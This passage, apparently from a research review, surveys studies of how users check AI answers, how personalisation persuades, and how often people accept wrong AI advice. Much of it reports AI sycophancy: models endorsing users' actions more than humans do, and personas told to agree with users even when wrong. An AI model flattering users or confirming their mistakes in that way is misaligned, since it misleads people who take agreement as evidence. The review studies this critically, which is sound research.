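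The written requests suggest that better-fitting answers do not explain the whole rise in accepted errors. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 13 points. Roughly eight points come from fewer people naming the violation, and the other five from fewer people asking for some other change. Some of the rejections that disappeared were probably based on taste, so people had avoided a wrong answer by luck. The eight points are closer to a real loss of error detection, but that difference was not statistically significant.

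Whether the shift helps users depends on how often the assistant is right. A call is correct when someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. In the experiment, two answers in three were wrong, and correct calls fell from 61 to 57 per 100 when people were asked about their preferences. If 80 of every 100 answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, correct calls would rise from 61 to 70. The questions would then be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about 4.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is only an illustration, because people who met fewer errors would probably behave differently. It also counts rejecting a right answer on grounds of taste as a mistake.

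### Broken constraints and false facts

All the planted errors in the main study were constraint violations. Zheng and colleagues chose this type of error after a pilot in which 21 people each judged three answers: a correct one, one that broke a constraint and one with a factual error. The factual error contradicted the supporting source but broke no stated requirement, so participants had to open the source and compare it with the answer to find the error. Six of the 21 found the constraint violation and one found the factual error.

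The difference is in the direction one would expect if people check fit more easily than accuracy, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. The same people judged both kinds of error, so only those who found exactly one help show which kind is easier to find. If the person who found the factual error also found the violation, five people found only the violation and nobody found only the factual error. If the two kinds were equally easy to find, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.06. If the person who found the factual error missed the violation, the split is six to one and the probability is about 0.13. Both probabilities are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

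The separate rates are just as imprecise. Six out of 21 is 29%, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. For one out of 21, the range is from almost zero to about 24%, so the two ranges overlap. Each participant also saw the two errors in different scenarios, and the error may have been easier to notice in one scenario than in the other.

The researchers dropped factual errors because, if almost nobody finds an error, an experiment cannot show whether questions make people find it less often. The main study therefore measures how well people check fit, and does not test the cyclist's original problem, a false claim about the returns policy.

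The main study shows that people don't always check an answer, even when they have what they need to do so in front of them. Participants who were asked no questions used 39% of the wrong answers unchanged, although the constraint and the sentence that broke it were on the same screen.

### Two explanations

One explanation for the effect of the questions comes from the theory of *grounding*, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in 1991. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes grounding as the process by which people reach an understanding good enough for their conversation's purposes, with as little joint effort as possible. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) adds that something becomes common ground only when the speakers have enough evidence that they understand and accept it. Acknowledgements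 and requests for clarification provide such evidence, and *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) uses them to measure grounding between people and AI models.

A clarifying question starts this process. Suppose the assistant asks the cyclist about delivery, she chooses free delivery, and the recommendation opens with a shop that delivers free. She now has good evidence that the assistant understood her, and by the ordinary rules of conversation she can move on. But the exchange established only her preference about delivery and nothing about the shop's returns policy, which appears in the same paragraph. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people in this position treat the whole choice of seller as settled.

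*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* notes that once people have agreed on a way to refer to something, they tend to keep using it even when a more efficient one is available. That would fit the reluctance to look again. However, keeping a familiar name for an object is very different from overlooking a violated requirement, so the theory makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

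The second explanation is personalisation. When a user has just asked for free delivery and the answer offers it, the answer seems carefully written for her, so she may check it less. This effect would come from the answer's content, regardless of how the assistant learned her preference.

The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because asking and tailoring always went together. The paragraph followed the participant's choice if the assistant had asked about that part, and a random option if it had not. Both explanations therefore predict more acceptance in the parts the assistant asked about.

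Zheng and colleagues think that both the questions and the personalisation played a part. People who were asked questions felt less need to double-check and reported fewer requirements to keep track of. Because those feelings concerned the answer as a whole, the researchers doubt that personalisation alone would produce them. This is not a strong argument, since an answer that already suits the reader in two places out of three also leaves less to keep track of.

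Researchers would need two more groups to separate the grounding explanation from the personalisation one. The first group would answer the questions and then receive randomly chosen options. The second would be asked nothing during the conversation but would receive options that matched preferences the researchers had learned some days earlier. If the first group accepted more violations, that would suggest grounding, and if the second did, personalisation. The first group would be awkward to run because participants would notice the assistant ignoring their answers, for example if they asked for free delivery and were offered an express courier.

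Familiarity may also contribute. Participants had read about two of the three parts before they saw the answer, which would speed up their reading under either explanation. This familiarity might also lead them to look for the option they had chosen and stop when they found it.

### Does tailoring work without the questions?

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of personalisation. All 240 participants, US adults with some stock market experience, filled in the same questionnaire about their circumstances, values and personality. The groups differed only in whether the AI used their answers.

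Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with the AI and then ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. With *context-based* personalisation, it tied its arguments to details such as the person's job, household, income and values. With *style-based* personalisation, it matched its tone to the person's personality. Some participants got both kinds and some got neither. The AI used the same company data and the same sequence of arguments for everyone.

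With context-based personalisation, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking. Style-based personalisation had no reliable effect. The share who changed their ranking rose from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

On average, the people who moved rated the AI's ranking about as correct with context-based personalisation (5.42 out of 7) as without it (5.38), and the researchers detected no change in trust. They did report feeling more influenced by the AI (5.20 against 4.46), so being aware of the influence evidently did not cancel it.

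Tailoring can therefore change decisions even when everyone has answered the same questions. This makes personalisation a credible explanation for at least part of what Zheng and colleagues found, and it is consistent with the unchanged trust ratings. However, the tailoring experiment used companies chosen so that any ranking was defensible, which means that a participant who moved towards the AI's ranking had not accepted an error. The experiment measures persuasion and cannot show whether tailoring hides mistakes. It also produced some evidence against an effect of tailoring. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company shifted towards the AI's favourite by almost the same amount with context-based personalisation (27.6 points) as without it (27.4).

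Personalizing an AI's arguments does not always make them more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. An AI then argued against the experts, and for some participants it used analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget turned against it, and the analogies made no detectable difference. When the AI's tone was neutral, the analogies made it less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts.

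The results may conflict because the experiments used different kinds of tailoring. An analogy from gardening is not a reason to support or oppose a flood budget, whereas a person's income and household affect how much investment risk makes sense for them. The tailoring went further in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where the preference determined which product or shop the assistant recommended. This explanation fits all three results, but it is a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

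*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether personalisation makes people accept wrong advice. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI. The AI used earlier conversations with one group, answers to a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. At the end, everyone had to list unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 suggestions by the AI. Ten were possible, such as resetting a router, and ten were impossible, such as slicing bread. Participants believed they would earn more for plausible uses.

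Akbulut and colleagues found no detectable effect of personalisation on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. The estimated increases were 0.12 suggestions out of ten for the memory group and 0.17 for the questionnaire group. Even allowing for sampling error, an increase of much more than 0.5 is unlikely. The memory group did accept about 0.5 more *possible* suggestions than people without personalisation, but this was an exploratory result that the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

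The paperclip suggestions were the same for everyone, so the experiment tested whether five days of tailored conversation made people less critical of untailored advice on another subject. It found no sign of that. Zheng and colleagues likewise found extra acceptance only in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. As in the stock and flood experiments, every participant had supplied personal information at the start, so none of the three studies isolates the effect of asking.

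## Whether users take agreement with their own views as a sign of quality

Suppose the cyclist asks the assistant which earbuds with a USB-C port to buy at her local shop, and mentions that the shop takes back opened pairs. The port and the shop are preferences, while what she says about returns is a belief. The assistant should recommend a pair that fits her preferences, but agreeing with her about returns helps her only if she is right.

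*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The personalisation experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues did not test it, because the AI's position did not depend on the participant's.

People might accept an answer more readily when it agrees with them because they look less closely at claims they already believe, or because hearing their view from someone else makes them more confident in it. They might also reason that a source that agrees with them is probably right, which is often sensible.

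### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the cyclist knows the correct returns policy for 70% of shops. The assistant looks each policy up and gets 80% right, and its mistakes are independent of hers. Because a shop either takes back opened pairs or doesn't, the two agree only when both are right, which happens 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), or both are wrong, which happens 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). When the assistant agrees with her, the chance that she is right therefore rises from 70% to about 90% (56 ÷ 62).

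Now suppose the assistant sometimes skips the lookup and repeats whatever she said.

| How often the assistant copies her | How often it agrees | Chance she is right when it agrees | Chance she is right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| Half the time | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | It never disagrees |

If an assistant always repeats a user's view, its agreement gives her no evidence that she is right. If it repeats her view half the time and checks the facts the rest of the time, its agreement is some evidence, but much weaker than she would think if she assumed it had checked every answer. Its disagreement is as informative as that of an assistant that always checks, because it disagrees only when it has checked. A user who suspects flattery should therefore discount the assistant's agreement but give its objections full weight.

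Even without copying, agreement is an unreliable sign of accuracy when the user and the assistant share an error. If the cyclist and the assistant both got the policy from the same outdated web page, they will both be wrong. Popular misconceptions have the same effect.

Agreement is weaker evidence about the assistant than about its answer. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and her assistant is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. The good one would agree with her 66% of the time and the poor one 54%, so a single agreement raises the chance that she has the good one from 50% to only 55%. If she were right half the time, agreement would not help her tell which one she has, and if she were usually wrong, it would be evidence that she has the poor one. People mostly ask for advice on subjects they don't know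 well, where agreement is least useful for judging an assistant.

People seem to pay little attention to whether opinions are independent. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted opinions that agreed only because they were redundant, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted.

### When the AI confirms a mistake

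*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied agreement on a task with a known answer. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate beside each image. At least one expert had reviewed the images' cell labels, so the researchers could tell when a participant and the AI were both wrong.

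The study looked for *false confirmation*, which happens when an AI's mistake matches the user's own and so seems to support it. It counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than five percentage points off. It compared cases in which the AI's figure was close to the pathologist's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with cases in which the two were more than 15 points apart.

| | AI close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction | AI far from the first estimate |
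|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's figure in the final estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the pathologist's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average movement towards the AI (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence in the final estimate (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts give extra weight to an AI that shares their error. The weights probably exaggerate this effect because the analysis covered only cases in which the *final* estimate was wrong. If a pathologist starts out wrong but adopts an accurate AI figure far from her own, her final estimate is right and the analysis leaves her out. This makes distant advice look less influential than it was. When the two figures are close together, it is also hard to tell statistically which one the pathologist followed. The simpler measure of movement towards the AI shows a much smaller gap. The gap in confidence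 is more striking, although the researchers reported it without a significance test.

The researchers had expected time pressure to make agreement matter more. With a ten-second timer running, the pathologists moved further towards the AI overall (0.55 against 0.49 without it), but how far they moved depended less on whether the AI agreed with them, perhaps because people in a hurry follow it either way.

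The AI in this experiment never saw the pathologists' estimates, so sycophancy cannot explain the errors they shared, which matched by chance. A sycophantic assistant would produce many more shared errors because it would repeat the user's mistakes. Even chance matches can do a lot of harm. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

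### Confirmation without information

In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the AI's agreement was not evidence that a participant's diagnosis was correct. The 81 participants read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. An AI voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and they chose again. Participants didn't know that the software had randomly decided in advance which cases the AI would confirm, whether or not their choices were good.

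| | AI confirmed the choice | AI contradicted the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before and after (out of 7) | 4.46 → 5.42 | 4.42 → 4.34 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 s | 6.0 s |

When the AI agreed with their diagnosis, participants changed it in only 4 of 324 cases. This supports Berger and colleagues' assumption that nobody abandons an answer the AI has just confirmed. It also means that the cyclist is very unlikely to correct her mistaken belief about returns right after an assistant repeats it.

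Participants may have decided faster when the AI agreed with them because they scrutinised its advice less, or because they had less to decide once their diagnosis had support. The experiment can't show whether they missed anything, because the researchers, who are not medical professionals, did not score the diagnoses for correctness.

Confidence rose by nearly a point after agreement and barely fell after disagreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both would have lost about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement.

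That argument overlooks that people could switch to the AI's answer. Suppose someone gives her first choice a 50% chance of being right and believes that the AI is right 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other two options. If the AI agrees, her confidence should rise to 75%. If it disagrees, she should switch to its diagnosis, which then has a 50% chance of being right. Her confidence in her final answer rises by 25 points when the AI agrees and does not change when it disagrees. This is roughly what happened in the experiment, and she has made no mistake in reasoning.

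People who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it are a better test of bias. In the same example, a contradiction should lower confidence in the original choice from 50% to 33%, about two-thirds as much as agreement would have raised it. The participants who kept their choice lost 0.36 points, a little over a third of the usual gain of 0.96 from agreement. That looks more like bias, though these participants may also have had the best reasons for their choice or the least faith in the AI.

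The experiment also compared a warm, human-sounding voice with a flat, machine-like one. Participants found the human-like voice more trustworthy, but agreement affected their confidence and decision time about equally with either voice. The estimate for changes of diagnosis is too imprecise to tell whether the effect of agreement differed between the voices.

### Ratings of assistants that take the user's side

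The best-known evidence that people prefer agreeable assistants comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first gave more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done to 11 AI models, all now at least a year old, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of the 2,000 cases where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

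Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with an AI that either backed or criticised them. The table gives the estimated effect of an AI taking the participant's side, in points on scales that run up to 7.

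| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
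| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants took agreement as a sign of quality, rating replies that agreed with them about 9% to 15% higher. Agreement affected their beliefs about the dispute more than their opinion of the adviser. When the researchers labelled the same replies as coming from a human or an AI, participants thought less of the adviser labelled as an AI, but its replies swayed them just as much.

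The live chat in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two AIs. One had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some participants were presumably in the right, and they had good reason to give low marks to an AI that kept condemning them. The live chat therefore shows that people prefer an AI that supports them to one that accuses them, but it doesn't show that they prefer flattery to an honest assessment.

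The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence because the disputes had an outside verdict, although it came from a popular vote on a moral question. None of the experiments included a neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as taking their side.

### Do people notice that an assistant is flattering them?

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reported that participants called the agreeable and critical AIs objective at the same rate, and inferred that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence for this is thin, because few participants described either AI as objective. After reading the AI's reply or finishing the chat, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of it. According to the preprint, 7% of those who saw the agreeable AI's responses called it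 objective, unbiased or something similar, compared with 8% for the critical AI. The difference was not significant.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether people noticed the flattery, since more than nine in ten did not mention objectivity, but it does show that some people mistake support for impartiality. The wording of the replies may help to explain why. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship, without ever saying outright that it was fine.

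People who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced by its agreement, as one would expect if they treated it as an independent second opinion. But the researchers did not control how objective people found the adviser, so being influenced by its agreement may have led people to consider it more objective.

People seem better at spotting agreeableness when they can compare AIs. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave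 the most useful advice, while people who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Together with the ratings in *Science*, this suggests that people like agreement partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. A person rating a single conversation may express that liking as a high score for quality simply because they were asked to rate quality.

### More flattery does not earn higher ratings

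Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the ordinary assistant that was missing from the *Science* experiments. They tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with four *personas*, or ways of behaving. Written instructions set three of them: an objective persona that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one that supported the user but could still raise concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one that agreed even when that made it less accurate. The fourth was the model's default behavior.

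All four personas were about equally accurate on standard test questions when nobody challenged them, but their accuracy differed greatly once a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

| Persona | Correct, no pressure | Correct after repeated pressure | Accepted the user's framing of a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 59% |
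| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 72% |

The first two columns come from different tests, so they are comparable only down the column, not across.

In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four personas. The objective persona averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The ordinary assistant averaged 4.41 and 4.26, the highest of the four. Neither sycophantic persona's scores differed significantly from these, so users may not actually prefer the ordinary assistant, but there is no sign that extra flattery raised satisfaction or trust.

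One reason may be that the ordinary assistant was already flattering. When users said they liked a piece of work, it gave more positive feedback in about 95% of the comparisons with a clear difference. The figure was slightly lower for the two sycophantic personas and 65% for the objective one.

The "accuracy-approval gap" in the title compares accuracy on one set of tasks with approval on another. The policy questions had no right answers, so nobody in the study had to choose between a false answer they liked and a true one they didn't. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written, and an AI grader scored the drafts. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points out of 5, with no detectable difference between personas after adjusting for the quality of the first draft.

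The ratings also can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective persona expressed it. Naveed and Fain told this persona to stay respectful, but participants rated it the least respectful of the four (3.66, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona). The *Science* experiments provide some indirect evidence, since a warm, friendly style did not change how strongly agreement convinced people that they were in the right. Tone may therefore affect how people rate an assistant more than whether they believe it.

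Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary assistant. On a contested question, losing some confidence may well be a good thing, but users might not give a high satisfaction score to an assistant that causes it.

### Allowing for the flattery

If users know that an assistant tends to agree, they can give its agreement less weight. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found signs that they do. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

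Even the ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to grow. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

One-sided advice can still help users if it contains facts and counterarguments they had not thought of. The gap between the two sides shrank more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users know roughly how much an AI slants its advice and correct for it.

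This correction should fail when an AI is more flattering than people are used to or when they have little experience with AI, and the results point in that direction in both cases. The extra-sycophantic AI narrowed the gap less, though it did not measurably widen it compared with no AI. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less.

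Users also found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. This result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who compared support with condemnation, because this study compared an already agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one. Together with the results for the four personas, both findings fit a pattern in which ratings rise as an assistant stops criticising the user, level off around the agreeableness of today's ordinary models, and may then fall. If so, companies that train assistants on user approval would have a reason to keep the present level of flattery, but less reason to increase it.

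Findings conflict on how agreement affects people's judgement, and the type of decision may explain why. Someone dividing an investment has little pride at stake and can use a new fact. In a quarrel with a friend, the user is the AI's only source about what happened, so the AI has few independent facts to offer. The *Science* experiments had no group without an AI, so they cannot show whether the supportive AI made people more self-righteous or the critical one made them less so.

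### Choosing an adviser who disagrees

People sometimes pick an adviser that recommends the opposite of what their values seem to favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each one. For someone who put friendship above achievement, the replies looked like this:

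| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, opposite decision | Stay at home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |
| Same values, same decision | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Different values, same decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |

For advice on a similar decision, participants most wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative based on what they care about.

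This result may be less surprising than it seems, because two of the three advisers recommended the decision that matched the participant's values and so split the votes of anyone who wanted that recommendation. Together they got 60%. If people had cared only about the decision and had been evenly divided over it, the dissenting adviser would have come first with 50%. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so a participant who valued friendship but would have stayed at home anyway was counted as choosing disagreement. Still, the adviser that matched participants on both counts got only 31%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always choose the adviser that agrees with them most.

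The preference faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology, giving money to charity or screening job applicants. The dissenting adviser lost 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that shared both their values and their decision, and no adviser was then a clear favourite. This is possibly because people can ignore advice, whereas an AI acting for them will carry out its own decision. But participants could also see the advisers' replies at the first stage and had to guess them at the second, which may partly explain the change.

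They also turned down all three advisers more often when the AI would do more than give advice. They did so in 12% of choices when it would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act.

Some people go to an assistant because they expect it to agree. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven people who used chatbots heavily in daily life. Two of them regularly asked chatbots to confirm choices they were already leaning towards, including clothes, housing and course timetables. A computer science student consulted a chatbot instead of friends when he wanted to justify an impulse purchase, because he knew that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear. Its agreement helped him go ahead, though he did not take it as evidence that the purchase was sensible.

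Another of the seven interviewees used a chatbot for the opposite purpose. She already knew the purchase would be an impulse buy and wanted something other than herself to tell her not to make it. The chatbot did, and she didn't buy the item. Seven interviews are too few to show how common either habit is.

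## How often wrong facts get past users

In an experiment reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people in the United States to choose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, with the back seats folded down. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date.

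Both groups got more than 90% of the first four, routine choices right, and the AI group took about half as long (1.6 minutes per choice against 3.4). For the fifth, the researchers picked a car that the AI tool often got wrong. The tool tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. On this choice, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

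The search logs show that none of the 27 people in the AI group who got the wrong figure caught the error. All 27 chose the wrong car, and none searched again after seeing the abnormally small number. With so few people, the true detection rate could be as high as about 13%. The other 24 people in the group chose correctly, but the tool had given them the right figures, so they had no error to catch. Some of them had worded the question differently from the instructions, and 11 had run four or more searches, all of which returned correct answers.

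Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, which Spatharioti and colleagues take as a sign that the AI group didn't know about the error. The lack of follow-up searches is better evidence, because the ratings covered all five choices, four of which had gone well. The AI group also enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, versus 3.1).

The cyclist's false returns policy is the same sort of error. The tool compared the two cars on the measure the shopper had asked about, so the answer fitted the request. Only someone who already knew roughly how big the car was could have found the number odd.

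### Wrong advice on reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled the AI's accuracy. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

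Participants could consult ChatGPT on the same screen, and did so on about half the questions. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. The table shows how often people followed the advice when they asked for it. The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c), calculated from those rates as if one person had given all the answers.

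| Experiment and group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no time limit | 93% | 80% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Second: no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Second: 30 seconds per question | 67% | 72% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Third: payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% in the first experiment includes people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence. People without the AI got 46% of the puzzles right, while those who had it got 71% right when its advice was correct and 32% when it was wrong.

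That is a fall of about 14 points, averaged over every question where wrong advice was available, including the many where the participant never opened the chat. If an unopened chat made no difference, the fall on questions where people consulted it was about 27 points (14 ÷ 0.53). So of every 80 questions on which people took a wrong answer from the AI, they would have got roughly 27 right on their own. In most of the rest, the AI probably confirmed a mistake or failed to correct one.

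Access to the AI also raised confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half its advice was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

The 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles with or without the AI, but there is no good evidence that it changed how selectively they followed advice. It did make rejecting wrong advice less useful, because people under time pressure who rejected it usually gave a different wrong answer instead of the right one.

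In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others (42% against 20%) and followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. The software chose at random which questions got wrong advice, so feedback on one answer gave no clue about the next. The improvement probably came from working the puzzles out, since these participants also did much better than the others when they had no AI (64% right against 42%).

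Even so, the payment and feedback did not make wrong advice less damaging. People who got them scored 46% when wrong advice was available, 19 points below their score without the AI. For everyone else, the gap was 12 points. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the AI.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and everyday advice seldom comes with feedback this quick.

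### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's willingness to decline to answer when they don't know. Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, and the small model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

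In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants were also paid for accuracy. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
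|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment (counting the first experiment and its repeat as one), the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. The results were much the same, so advice can affect people even when they don't look for it.

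The second experiment also measured confidence. Unpaid people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI rated their confidence at 76 on average and got 10% right.

Payment made people consult the AI a little less (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment), and they got more answers right when they had access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. Payment did make people decline more often in some comparisons, but the increase was small compared with the drop that the AI caused, and AI did not detectably weaken the effect of payment.

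Based on the table, paid participants without AI in the third experiment lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions, because they answered wrongly 32% of the time and correctly 27% of the time. Those with AI answered wrongly 76% of the time and lost about 36 cents. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

Participants in these experiments, and in those of Shaw and Nave, had not told the AI about any goals or tastes, yet they still accepted wrong advice most of the time. So when a shopper accepts a false claim about a returns policy, it may not be because the policy suits her. She might have accepted a false claim she didn't care about just as readily. To show that matching a user's preferences makes false claims more acceptable, an experiment would have to keep the false claim the same and vary how well it matches them.

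### Why a careful user may check only the fit

One explanation for missed errors is that looking for them costs more than it is worth. A check makes sense when

(chance of error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check.

Suppose the cyclist values her time at €12 an hour and is considering €60 earbuds. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance she will want to return them, so a shop that refuses opened pairs would cost her €12 on average. Suppose also that the wrong charging port would cost her €12 in cables and annoyance, and that the assistant is equally likely to make either mistake.

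| | Constraint check: does the answer describe a USB-C port? | Fact check: does the shop really take back opened pairs? |
|---|---|---|
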